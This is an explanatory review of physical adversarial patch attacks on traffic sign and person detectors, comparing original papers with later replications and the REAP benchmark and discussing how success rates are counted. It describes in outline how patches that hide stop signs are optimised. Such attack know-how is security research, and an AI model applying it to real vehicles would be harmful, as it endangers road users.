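# Replications of traffic sign patch attacks on newer object detectors

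## What is a patch attack on a traffic sign detector, and what counts as replicating one?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, optimised against a machine-learning model, that an attacker places on or near an object to cause the model to make a mistake. On a traffic sign, the patch may be a pair of stickers or a print that covers the whole sign. The attacked model is an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. Carmakers use object detectors for traffic sign recognition (TSR), which detects road signs with a camera and shows them to the driver or acts on them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and found that at least 13 had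 camera-based TSR.

The earliest attempts to fool detectors failed. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) describes printed signs that did not reliably evade detection as the camera approached, probably because the distance kept changing. A follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested two ordinary detectors on stop signs that another group had designed to fool a classifier, a model that gives one label to an already cropped image. Both detectors still found the signs. A detector has to locate a sign anywhere in the scene and at any size, so a pattern must work across many positions and scales to fool it.

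Between 2018 and 2022, several groups overcame this difficulty and reported that their patches hid a sign from the detector in most video frames. Later groups rebuilt those attacks, tried them on newer detectors and on cars, and often measured much lower success rates. The meaning of that drop depends on what each group repeated and how it counted successes.

### From image to boxes

Two-stage detectors first propose regions of the image and then classify them. In Faster R-CNN, the best-known example, a neural network turns the image into a grid of numerical features, and a small "region proposal network" scores template boxes of many sizes and shapes on whether they contain an object of any kind. Typically 300 proposals go to the second stage, according to *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016). The detector crops the features under each proposal, and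 the second stage assigns a class and adjusts the edges of the box. The detector can therefore miss a sign either because no proposal covers it or because the second stage rejects the proposal that does.

One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for live video. The usual example is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family that began in 2016. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes YOLO v2, which divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has coordinates, a probability that it contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The detector multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability, discards boxes that score below a threshold, and then removes near-duplicates. YOLO26, which the company Ultralytics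 introduced in early 2026, no longer needs to remove near-duplicates (*YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8*, 2026).

Transformer detectors find objects with attention layers, which let features from any part of the image influence the prediction for any other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced the first one, DETR. DETR starts from a fixed number of learned "object queries", which *MDETR* (2021) likens to slots that the model has to fill. Each slot yields either one box with a class or the label "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one slot, so the model learns not to report the same sign twice. Under attack, attention might help the detector identify a partly covered sign from its surroundings, but it might also let a patch disturb predictions well beyond the area it covers.

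### Making a patch

Eykholt and colleagues adapted an algorithm called RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), originally written against classifiers. Their version looks for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{s,b} P_{\text{stop}}\big(s,b;\,f(x+T_x(M\cdot\delta))\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(M\cdot\delta)+\mathrm{NPS}(M\cdot\delta)$$

Here $x$ is a scene with a stop sign and $f$ is the detector. The mask $M$ confines the pattern to the sticker area, and $T_x$ moves and rotates the pattern to match the sign in that scene. The expression in square brackets is the highest stop-sign probability that the detector gives to any box $b$ in any cell $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages this probability over many simulated views. $\mathrm{TV}$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $\mathrm{NPS}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot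 reproduce.

The computer then calculates how a small change in each pixel of the pattern would change the total (the gradient), shifts the pixels in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this on new views. Once the highest stop-sign score stays below the detection threshold, the attacker prints the pattern. The averaging is essential because in Eykholt and colleagues' first trials, the pattern stopped working as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image. They therefore placed and rotated the sign at random in every round. The smoothness penalty also helped, because coarse, pixelated patterns lost their effect at a distance.

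Two later attacks refined this recipe. *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB; Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) added a term that disrupts the detector's internal features as well as its final scores. It also pasted the sign into realistic road backgrounds from web searches instead of random ones. With the camera facing the sign, the backgrounds alone raised the success rate against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53%, and the extra term raised it to 60%. A hiding patch took about 35 minutes to compute. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (FTE; Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) also simulated camera blur and low resolution. Its target, YOLO v5, outputs 25,200 candidate boxes for a 640-by-640-pixel image, so the attack discarded boxes that barely overlapped the sign and lowered the scores of the ten most confident boxes that remained.

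### Kinds of attack and measures of success

All of these are hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a sign that is there. An appearing attack makes the detector report a sign where there is none, so the optimisation raises a score instead of lowering it. Eykholt and colleagues tried this with stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

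Computing the gradient requires the detector's internal parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and both optimises and tests the patch on it. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the patch on one model, the surrogate, and tests it on another that the attacker cannot inspect. Transfer results vary widely. RP2 stickers made for YOLO v2 hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 18.9% of outdoor frames, while Jia and colleagues' hiding attack reached 71% to 98% on four other detectors. Jia and colleagues had trained all four on the same Chinese sign images as the surrogate.

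The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of signs or frames on which the attack works. Papers use different denominators, which matters because detectors also miss signs without patches. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 signs with no patch present, a clean miss rate of 20%, and misses 50 once they carry a patch. Counting every miss gives an ASR of 50%. *REAP*, a benchmark of real road photographs by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, counts only signs that the detector finds without a patch. If the original 20 stay missed, its formula gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

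Both Eykholt et al. and Zhao et al. counted as a success every frame in which the detector missed the attacked sign, including frames in which it would have missed the bare sign too. At 20 to 25 m, the SIB attack succeeded in 89% of frames, averaged over four viewing angles, and YOLO v3 missed the bare sign in about 15% of frames at the same distance and angles. Excluding those misses would lower the success rate only to an estimated 87%. The same correction would lower a measured rate of 30% to roughly 18%, so it matters far more for the low rates that later papers report.

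The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real signs that the detector misses or misclassifies at a fixed confidence threshold. It includes signs the detector would miss without a patch, so it needs to be compared with the FNR on unpatched signs. The threshold also matters because a hiding attack only has to push the sign's score below it. Eykholt and colleagues set YOLO v2's threshold at 0.1, which makes hiding a sign difficult. The Faster R-CNN software in their transfer test has a default threshold of 0.8, which should have made hiding easier, but the stickers still had a success rate of only 18.9%.

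Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on a single threshold. For each class, the evaluator gradually lowers the threshold and tracks what share of the real objects the detector finds and what share of its boxes are correct. The area under the curve of these two values is the average precision, and mAP is the mean over all classes, often also over several standards of how tightly a box must fit. A successful attack lowers mAP. Developers also use mAP to rank detectors on unpatched photographs, but a higher score there does not by itself mean greater resistance to patches. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, *YOLO26* (2026) lists 53.1% for a mid-sized version of the transformer detector RT-DETR and 59.9% for the largest version of RF-DETR.

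### The original claims

RP2, SIB and FTE are the early sign attacks that later researchers have most often rebuilt. Wang, Xie and colleagues took the rates below from the original papers as the standard for their own reproductions. All three are white-box results and measure success at frame level, from the detector's output on each image.

| Attack | Detector | What went on the sign | Distance | Success rate |
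|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | YOLO v2 | Two rectangular stickers on a stop sign | Up to 9 m | 63.5% |
| SIB (published 2019) | YOLO v3 | Stickers over 20–25% of a stop sign | 5–25 m | 60.5% |
| FTE (2022) | YOLO v5 | Altered face of a 40 km/h speed-limit sign | Up to 30 m | 98.8% |

The RP2 figure comes from several seconds of outdoor video, in which the attack worked in 146 of 230 frames. Indoors the same kind of stickers reached 85.0%, and a poster covering the whole stop sign reached 72.5% outdoors. Zhao and colleagues measured their headline rate for SIB, "up to 92.4%", indoors; their average outdoors, facing the sign, was 60%. They also attacked Faster R-CNN directly. Jia and colleagues report 96.48% over 824 frames when they drove towards the FTE sign at 20 to 30 km/h, slightly below the figure in the table. In some of their other tests, such as the longest distances on a cloudy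 day, the hiding attack worked in only half the frames.

These numbers can't be used to rank the attacks because the test conditions differed. FTE could alter the entire face of the sign, and it targeted a detector that its authors had trained on 50 classes of Chinese traffic sign. RP2 and SIB could alter a much smaller area, and they targeted general-purpose detectors for which a stop sign is one of 80 everyday objects.

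### Three things called replication

Some researchers rebuild an attack and run it on the type of detector it was designed for. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, did this for RP2 and measured 61.0%, compared with 63.5% in the original. Results this close are good evidence that the method works roughly as published, at least under similar conditions, but they provide no evidence about newer detectors. Results that disagree are harder to interpret, because none of the three teams released its code and a reconstruction can differ from the original in unpublished settings.

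Re-optimising means using the same recipe to compute a new patch against a newer detector, with full access to that detector. Hingun and colleagues did this with RP2 and a second algorithm, DPatch, on Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOF and the transformer detector DINO. This is the most direct test of robustness because the patch targets the model being tested. A successful patch shows that the detector is vulnerable, but a failure shows only that this recipe, with this much effort, did not find a good patch. The recipe may not suit the new model. RP2's loss, for instance, takes a maximum over grid cells, but DETR has slots instead, so someone has to rewrite the loss and may do it poorly. To show that the newer detector is an improvement, researchers must also test an older one with the same scenes, patch size and computing effort.

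The easiest option is to show an old patch to a new detector, which makes the test a transfer attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues printed RP2, SIB and FTE signs and filmed them for a set of detectors that included YOLOv8 and two transformer models, YOLOS and DETR. This approach tests what an attacker could do to a car whose software is secret, but it is poor evidence of how well a patch made for the new detector would work. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran into this problem when they obtained the original stop-sign images from the SIB team and tested them on a Faster R-CNN from a different software library. The image made for Faster R-CNN succeeded only 5.2% of the time over distances of up to 45 m. The target belonged to the same family as the model that SIB had attacked, so a low transfer rate need not reflect any advance in detector design. A high rate would be much more informative, since it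 would show that an attacker could exploit the new detector without tailoring a patch to it.

### Why a later rate might be lower

Detectors may have improved through better architectures or more varied training data. If so, freshly optimised patches should do worse on new detectors than on old ones under identical conditions.

The early tests may instead have overstated the attacks' success by using few signs, short videos and favourable staging. Zhao and colleagues' own experiments give this some support. Their attack on YOLO v3 hid a stop sign on a pole in 92.4% of indoor frames and 53% of outdoor frames, and removing the pole raised the outdoor rate to 76.6%. If staging explains most of the drop, the attacks should also succeed less often on the old detectors in more realistic scenes.

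Finally, the replicated attacks may be weaker than the originals. SIB lost about half its success against YOLO v3 without its realistic backgrounds and extra loss term, so a replication that gets one or two such details wrong could produce a low rate on any detector. If so, more computation, better losses or more training views should raise the rate. Hingun and colleagues found their own low rates surprising, so they ran additional attacks as a check. Such checks make this explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, because an untried attack may be stronger. More than one explanation could also be true. A newer detector could be somewhat more robust than YOLO v2 even if most of its good result comes from a harder test or a poorly tuned patch.

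## Do the early results hold when the attacks are rebuilt and moved to newer detectors?

The two main attempts to rebuild the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks come from one group at the University of California, Irvine, and Ningfei Wang is first author of both papers. The first dates from 2023, and the second appeared at a security conference in early 2025. They aren't fully independent, because the second reuses at least one set of measurements from the first.

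### Rebuilding without the code

Wang, Luo and colleagues asked the original teams for their code, but none could supply it, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE from the published descriptions. For SIB, they printed the stop-sign images that Zhao and colleagues had used in their physical tests. Wang, Xie and colleagues later rebuilt all three attacks, again after consulting the original authors, and tested each on the original type of detector over the original distances.

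| Attack | Detector | Original success rate | Rebuilt success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The replicated results for RP2 and FTE were within three percentage points of the published figures, about as close as one could hope for with printed signs and outdoor light. The result for SIB was 24 points higher than published. Wang, Xie and colleagues think such gaps most likely come from differences in the optimisation settings and in the real-world images used to make the patches.

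The high SIB figure is the mean of four distance bands between 5 and 25 m, in which YOLO v3 missed the sign in 56.6%, 82.0%, 99.2% and 100% of frames. In the group's 2023 tests, YOLO v3 found an unpatched stop sign in every frame up to 20 m and in 80.1% of frames from 20 to 25 m, so the patch probably caused nearly all of those misses, and the high figure isn't the result of lax counting. The rebuilt SIB seems to be a stronger attack than the original.

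The range of sign sizes used to optimise a patch can alone make a difference this large. In a simulation, Wang, Luo and colleagues compared two RP2 patches for YOLO v2 that they had optimised on different size ranges. The patch optimised on signs 30 to 100 pixels across hid the sign in 6.7% of frames at 4 to 5 m and in 68.3% at 10 to 15 m. The patch optimised on signs 30 to 416 pixels across hid it in 98.6% and 0% of frames at those distances. A team working only from the paper must choose such a range for itself, so two careful teams could easily produce patches that work at very different distances.

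### The same attacks under other conditions

The rebuilt rates match the originals only when the conditions match too. Eykholt and colleagues filmed their RP2 stop sign while approaching it from 30 feet (about 9 m) until it left the camera's view. Wang, Luo and colleagues copied that set-up and measured the 61.0% already mentioned. They then filmed the sign as a driver would see it, with the sign at the roadside and a phone camera moving along the lane from 45 m to 4 m away. They divided the approach into nine distance bands and used at least 400 frames for each detection rate.

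In the roadside videos, YOLO v2 missed the RP2 sign in 41.8% of frames at 4 to 5 m and in 10.0% at 5 to 10 m. It missed no bare signs at these distances, which are roughly the range in which the original team tested RP2. The slanted view is the obvious reason for the drop in the attack's success, although the original tests also included frames closer than 4 m and the roadside videos don't.

FTE varied even more. Against YOLO v5, the same group has measured three very different success rates for it:

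- 98.7% with the detector type and distances of Jia and colleagues;
- 47.5% on a stop sign from 0 to 30 m, in the later paper;
- about 12% on a roadside stop sign from 4 to 30 m, averaged over the six nearest bands in the 2023 paper.

Part of the explanation is probably that the stop-sign versions confined the pattern to a patch instead of redrawing the whole sign. That can't explain the gap between the two stop-sign results, and neither paper gives a reason for it.

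The original images from the SIB team did much worse than the reconstruction. On YOLO v3, they hid the roadside sign in no frames from 5 to 15 m, 9.6% from 15 to 20 m and 61.8% from 20 to 25 m. The average was about 18%, while the rebuilt attack later reached 84.5% over the same distances. Roadside filming alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since Zhao and colleagues measured 72% when they drove past their own roadside sign at 30 km/h on a straight road. The Irvine group may have used a different copy of YOLO v3, or printing may have degraded some of the pattern on their full-size signs, each of which they assembled from several sheets of paper.

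The SIB image made for Faster R-CNN did even worse, with a success rate of 5.2%. The detector found the sign in every frame from 4 to 40 m and missed it in 46.8% of frames from 40 to 45 m. Zhao and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 67% for their Faster R-CNN attack between 5 and 25 m, facing the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues call their own result anomalous and suspect that a difference between the two pre-trained models caused it. If they are right, the success rate fell from 67% to zero at the same distances even though the detector's basic design had not changed.

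### Signs the detector misses anyway

Success rates at longer distances have a different weakness, because some detectors also miss the sign when it has no patch. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign at 40 m appears a quarter as wide as one at 10 m. The 2017 paper *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* had already noted that, as signs get smaller in the image, YOLO fails to detect them well before Faster R-CNN does.

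In the roadside videos, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN detected the bare stop sign from much farther away than YOLO v2 did. YOLO v2 detected it in every frame up to 10 m, in 71.3% of frames from 10 to 15 m, in 31.3% from 15 to 20 m, and in none beyond that. YOLO v5 still detected it in 89.4% of frames from 25 to 30 m and in 25.3% from 35 to 40 m. Faster R-CNN detected it in every frame, even at 45 m.

Wang, Luo and colleagues published these clean detection rates, but their overall attack success rate counts every miss between 4 and 45 m. The highest success rate in the study is 71.2%, for RP2 on YOLO v2. Averaged over the same nine distance bands, the clean rates imply that YOLO v2 would have missed 66.4% of the signs with no patch on them.

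The table extends this calculation to the other attacks. Only the middle column of figures appears in the paper; the others are calculated here from its published detection rates. The last column is the drop in the detection rate divided by the rate for the bare sign.

| Detector and attack | Bare sign missed | Attacked sign missed | Difference (points) | Share of normal detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
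| YOLO v2, RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 4.8 | 14.4% |
| YOLO v3, SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 8.6 | 15.5% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 8.8 | 15.8% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 14.9 | 20.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 5.2 | 5.2% |

The patch adds more misses with each YOLO version, rising from about 5 points to 9 to 15, even though the raw miss rate falls from 71% to 53% to 41% and makes the newer versions seem harder to attack. FTE offers the fairest comparison because the group optimised it separately for YOLO v3 and YOLO v5 and filmed both signs in the same way. Its raw success rate falls by 12 points from v3 to v5, but its share of lost detections rises from 15.8% to 20.2%.

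A simplified case shows why this happens. Suppose a detector finds every bare sign up to a distance $c$ and none beyond it, and the test covers distances up to $R$. If a patch hides the sign in a share $q$ of the frames in which the detector would otherwise find it, the raw miss rate is

$$1-(1-q)\,\frac{c}{R}$$

If $q$ = 20% and the test range is 40 m, a detector that sees bare signs up to 10 m has a raw miss rate of 80%, while one that sees them up to 30 m has a raw miss rate of 40%. The patch is equally effective against both. The second detector misses fewer signs only because it can detect them from farther away, which is useful in a car but isn't adversarial robustness.

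These corrected figures are rough. The average gives the nearest band, which is only 1 m long, as much weight as the 5 m bands. Weighting by length shrinks the RP2 difference from 4.8 points to 1.2 and changes the others by less than a point. YOLO v2 also detected the attacked sign slightly *more* often than the bare one between 10 and 20 m, presumably because of chance differences between the videos, so a gap of a few points may mean little. Of the 41 metres covered, 35 lie beyond the range over which RP2 was originally tested. RP2 has a clear effect within 10 m, but a single average up to 45 m hides it by including signs too far away for YOLO v2 to detect at all.

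In the FTE results, YOLO v5 missed the attacked sign in fewer than 1% of frames between 5 and 20 m. The patch had a larger effect at longer range, where the detection rate fell from 89.4% to 48.4% at 25 to 30 m and from 52.3% to 3.9% at 30 to 35 m. The patch mostly delayed detection by several metres. In the group's driving simulation, that delay was too short to make a car run the stop sign.

The later paper has the same problem. Wang, Xie and colleagues list a white-box success rate of 56.8% for RP2 from 0 to 30 m and treat the attack as effective by the usual frame-level measure. That figure is the average of six rates, one for each distance band, which are identical to those from the 2023 roadside videos. In those videos, YOLO v2's miss rate for signs without the attack was 49.6% over the same six bands.

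Other researchers have counted successes in better ways. Jia and colleagues define a hiding success as a frame in which the detector finds the original sign and misses the altered one, though they divide by all frames. *ComplicitSplat* (2025), a study of camouflage in computer-generated 3D scenes, counts only views from which the detector finds the clean stop sign, and it gives the number of those views for each detector, such as 72 successes out of 114 for YOLOv11. *AdvScene* (2026) reports the raw success rate and a separate measure of the additional failures the patch causes. With either method, a detector wouldn't look more robust just because it has a longer range.

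### Six other detectors

For their transfer test, Wang, Xie and colleagues filmed the attacked stop signs outdoors at distances of 0 to 30 m. The six target detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOS, DETR, two versions of Faster R-CNN with different feature extractors, and Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline objects as well as box them. The basic designs of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are older than all three attacks, so only some of the targets count as newer detectors.

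The table compares the results with the transfer rates from the original papers. The last column averages the two nearest distance bands.

| Attack | Original transfer rate | Six-detector average, 0–30 m | Six-detector average, 0–10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 34.2% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 23.6% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 32.8% |

The three attacks averaged 39.1%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers, and Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the two averages as very similar. Individually, though, RP2's rate more than doubled, while SIB's fell slightly and FTE's fell by more than half.

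RP2's improvement is less surprising because the original figure came from only 249 frames and a single target, Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues also tested a poster covering the whole sign, which transferred to the same detector in 40.2% of outdoor frames. Still, the rebuilt RP2 did better than the original stickers even within 10 m, so the longer test range can't account for all of the increase. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer detectors generally resist the early attacks.

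SIB's apparent slight decline may be due to the baseline used. The 46.1% figure is the mean of eight outdoor results from Zhao and colleagues. In four of them, signs made with Faster R-CNN fooled other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames. In the other four, signs made with YOLO v3 did so in only 9% to 46% of frames, or 21% on average. Wang, Xie and colleagues used YOLO v3 for their white-box SIB tests. If they used the same signs in the transfer test, 21% is the better comparison, and the rebuilt SIB also outperformed the original.

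FTE is the only attack whose results fell steeply. The 89.8% that Jia and colleagues reported is an average over four detectors trained on the same images as their surrogate, with the camera facing the sign. The later test used a different sign, a patch instead of a whole altered face, and detectors that didn't share the surrogate's training images. Each of these changes would probably make transfer harder, and the test can't separate their effects from any improvement in the detectors. Shared training data seems especially important, since an attacker trying to fool an unknown car would rarely have the images its detector was trained on.

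Clean misses could have inflated the new rates too, and the paper gives no clean miss rates for the six detectors to rule this out. The average success rate rises from 28.8% in the nearest 5 m to 53.9% at 20 to 25 m, as expected if some of the detectors missed the bare sign at a distance. The figures up to 10 m are more reliable, because all four detectors in the 2023 study found every bare sign at that range and there is little reason to think that YOLOv8 or DETR would do worse. On that assumption, old patches still hide a nearby stop sign from these six detectors in about 30% of frames.

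The published rates are averages over all six detectors, so it is unclear what the 30% means for any one of them. Each might miss the sign in roughly a third of frames, or two might miss it nearly always and the other four never. The results therefore can't show whether YOLOv8 or the transformers resisted the patches better than Faster R-CNN. They do show that the old patches still work some of the time on academic detectors, although the same authors had much less success with them on production cars.

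### Person-hiding patches

Attempts to hide people instead of signs have produced starker failures. In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) optimised a small square pattern to repeat across a whole shirt. A volunteer wore the printed shirt outdoors, 2 m from the camera, and turned slightly from side to side for about six seconds, which gave some 200 frames per shirt.

The pattern made for YOLO v2 hid the wearer from that detector in 89% of frames, but its success rate was 0% on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. A second pattern, made for YOLO v3, hid the wearer from that detector in every frame, from YOLO v2 in 53% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in none.

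This is good evidence that transfer can fail completely. The shirt worked on the detector Niederhut made it for, so poor printing or bad light can't explain the zeros. But the experiment also shows that a failed transfer is a misleading measure of robustness. YOLO v3 failed in every frame against a pattern made for it, even though the older pattern had no effect on it.

The sign patches may have transferred better than the shirts because a person 2 m away is too easy to detect. YOLO v3's average confidence for the volunteer in an ordinary checkerboard shirt was 1.00, far above the detection threshold of 0.4, so a pattern had to cause a very large drop to count as a success. A stop sign 20 m away takes up far fewer pixels, and its confidence score probably starts closer to the threshold. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the rise in the sign patches' success rates with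 distance.

Niederhut also tried to reproduce three published clothing attacks. Two had published success rates of 63% and 50% for printed shirts against YOLO v2, and the third had been tested only digitally. All three scored 0% on YOLO v2, YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. At most, they lowered the detectors' confidence somewhat.

These zeros are much weaker evidence than the transfer results. Niederhut copied the patterns from screenshots of figures in the papers' PDFs, which may have lost fine detail. His own pattern's success rate fell from 89% to 7% when he shrank the test images to a quarter of their width, and he suggests that a similar loss of detail could have disabled the copied patches. One of the prints also seems to have been smaller than the original. None of the copies worked even on the detectors that the original papers had attacked, so it is impossible to tell whether the attacks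 or the copies were at fault.

*AdvSerial* (2026), which introduces a new attack on pedestrian detectors, tested several earlier person patches using their creators' official files rather than screenshots. All were versions made for YOLO v2. The two best hid people from YOLO v2 at rates of 69.1% and 64.8%, compared with 17.0% for a plain white patch. On Faster R-CNN, none of the earlier patches exceeded 30.3%, and the white patch reached 5.5%. So at least some published person patches work on their intended detector when researchers have the original files, but they are much less effective on another detector.

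For these rates, a person counts as found if the detector's box overlaps the true box by at least 50%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Raising the required overlap to 90% increases the white patch's "success rate" on YOLO v2 from 17.0% to 98.9%, because the detector still finds most of the people but rarely draws a box that precise.

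## How often do patches succeed on thousands of real road scenes?

Printing and filming signs is slow, so the physical tests described so far each used only a few. In 2023, Hingun and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft published REAP, a benchmark for testing patches on a much larger scale. It contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs, and its software can draw any patch onto any sign at a matching angle and brightness. They concluded that patch attacks "may present a smaller threat than previously believed". Their tables support that conclusion for small patches, but much less strongly for patches as large as those in the early papers.

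### Drawing a patch onto a photographed sign

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street-level images from around the world with every object outlined. Vistas puts all traffic signs in one class. Hingun and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a second Mapillary collection, labeled with more than 300 sign types, and used it to propose a type for each sign in Vistas. They corrected the proposed types partly with software and partly by hand. The main version of the benchmark keeps the 100 most common types. A simpler version, REAP-S, sorts the signs into 11 classes by shape and size, such as circles, octagons, and small and large diamonds.

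The software uses only a sign's outline to work out how the sign is tilted. It first takes the outline's convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around it, to fill gaps where something covers the sign's edge. It then fits an ellipse, or a polygon if the ellipse fits badly. If the shape doesn't match the sign's class, a person inspects it. The ends of the ellipse's axes, or four corners of the polygon, serve as reference points.

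Matching these four points to the same points on a flat drawing of the sign determines a perspective transform, because the transform has eight unknowns and each point supplies two equations. The transform makes the far edge of a turned sign shorter than the near edge, as it would appear in a photo. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler transform that can stretch and slant the patch but can't shorten one edge relative to the opposite one.

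For the brightness, the software computes two numbers for each sign. If $P$ is a pixel value in the digital patch, from 0 to 1, the value drawn on the photograph is

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the photographed sign and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. Suppose a sign stands in shade, with a 20th percentile of 0.15 and an 80th percentile of 0.45. Black in the patch becomes 0.15 and white becomes 0.45, so the patch keeps only 30% of its original contrast. Percentiles are safer than the very darkest and brightest pixels, which may be noise.

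Both steps are differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate gradients through them. An attacker can therefore optimise a patch directly on the photographs, taking into account how the patch will look on each sign.

To check the rendering, the team photographed 11 real signs, one per class, with and without a printed patch in four scenes with different lighting, which gave 44 pairs of photographs. They then drew each patch digitally onto the photograph of the bare sign and compared it with the real one. The perspective transform placed the patch's corners about a third more accurately than a method that only moved and scaled the patch. The percentile method matched the real pixel values slightly better than any alternative, with a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

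This check covers only the patch's appearance. A detector might still respond differently to the real and rendered patches, because an attack can depend on fine detail that barely affects the average pixel error. Running the detectors on both sets of photographs would have tested this more directly.

### One patch for every sign of a type

The main experiments are white-box, and the attacker makes one patch for each class of sign. The patch has to work on every sign of that class, in any street and any light. Hingun and colleagues consider this the more worrying threat, since someone could print one sticker design and use it on a very large number of signs. Making such a patch is also harder than the task in the early papers, where the patch only had to work on one known sign.

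The team optimised each patch on five photographs, or 50 in REAP-S, and tested it on the rest. They ran two attacks, RP2 and DPatch, each with two optimisers, Adam and projected gradient descent (PGD), usually for 1,000 steps. DPatch raises the detector's training loss, so it disturbs the positions of the predicted boxes as well as their classes. The main tables give results for DPatch with PGD.

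The three detectors were Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, all trained on the labelled Mapillary sign collection. An attack counts as successful if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong class:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{signs detected without the patch but not with it}}{\text{signs detected without the patch}}$$

Here "detected" means found and correctly classified. Unlike the early papers' counts, the formula leaves out signs that the detector misses even without a patch. But it counts an attack as successful when the detector finds the sign and misnames it, and the early hiding attacks got no credit for that.

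### The success rates

For the 100-class benchmark, Hingun and colleagues report false negative rates:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| Small (10 × 10 inches) | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| Medium (10 × 20 inches) | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Large (two of 10 × 20 inches) | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The small patch adds 11 to 18 percentage points to the share of signs missed. If the signs missed without a patch stay missed, that corresponds to an attack success rate (ASR) of roughly 12% to 21%. The same calculation for the large patches gives 48% to 67%.

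For REAP-S, the team published the ASR itself, together with results for the same attack on synthetic signs. These are clean drawings pasted into street scenes:

| Patch | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Photographed | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| Small | Synthetic | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| Medium | Photographed | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Medium | Synthetic | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
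| Large | Photographed | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |
| Large | Synthetic | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Two figures in the text of the paper are lower than those in this table. In the text, a small patch raises the false negative rate on REAP-S by only 8 to 12 points. In the table, the increase is 23 to 32 points, with rates rising from 20.2% to 50.5% for Faster R-CNN, from 17.1% to 48.6% for YOLOF and from 12.8% to 36.2% for DINO. According to the conclusion, clearly visible patches fool an undefended model on less than 28% of signs, but the lowest of the three small-patch success rates in the table is 28.0%, and the other two are about 39%.

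The table is almost certainly right. An ASR of 39.2% on the 79.8% of signs that Faster R-CNN normally detects should add about 31 points to its false negative rate, and the table shows an increase of 30. The class-by-class results in the appendix average to the same three ASRs. The text may contain wording from an earlier version of the paper, in which Hingun and colleagues gave the figure as less than 25%. That figure matched their tables at the time, when they averaged over all signs.

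The averaging method makes some difference in the published version too. Its ASRs are means over the 11 classes, so 133 pentagons count as much as 7,971 circles. If each class is weighted by its number of signs, a small patch defeats Faster R-CNN on about 32% of signs, YOLOF on about 30% and DINO on about 26%.

The attacks did better on REAP-S than on the full benchmark, which is surprising because Hingun and colleagues describe REAP-S as intuitively easier for the defender. One likely reason is that the attacker had 50 photographs to work with instead of five. The sign classes may also have helped the attacker. Small patches succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 89% of small diamonds but only 6% of large ones. A photograph doesn't directly show how big a sign is, so the detector probably has to tell the two classes apart by what is printed on them. If a patch covers enough of the print, the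 detector may report a large diamond instead of a small one, which counts as a successful attack even though the detector still found the sign. One of the team's detectors confused signs of the same shape in this way when a patch covered the entire face.

### Why synthetic signs mislead

In the synthetic test, the team used one drawing for each sign class, placed it at random in a photograph and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. They optimised each patch on 50 backgrounds and tested it on 2,000 others. They also adjusted the confidence thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests, so a difference in those misses can't explain the higher success rates on synthetic signs.

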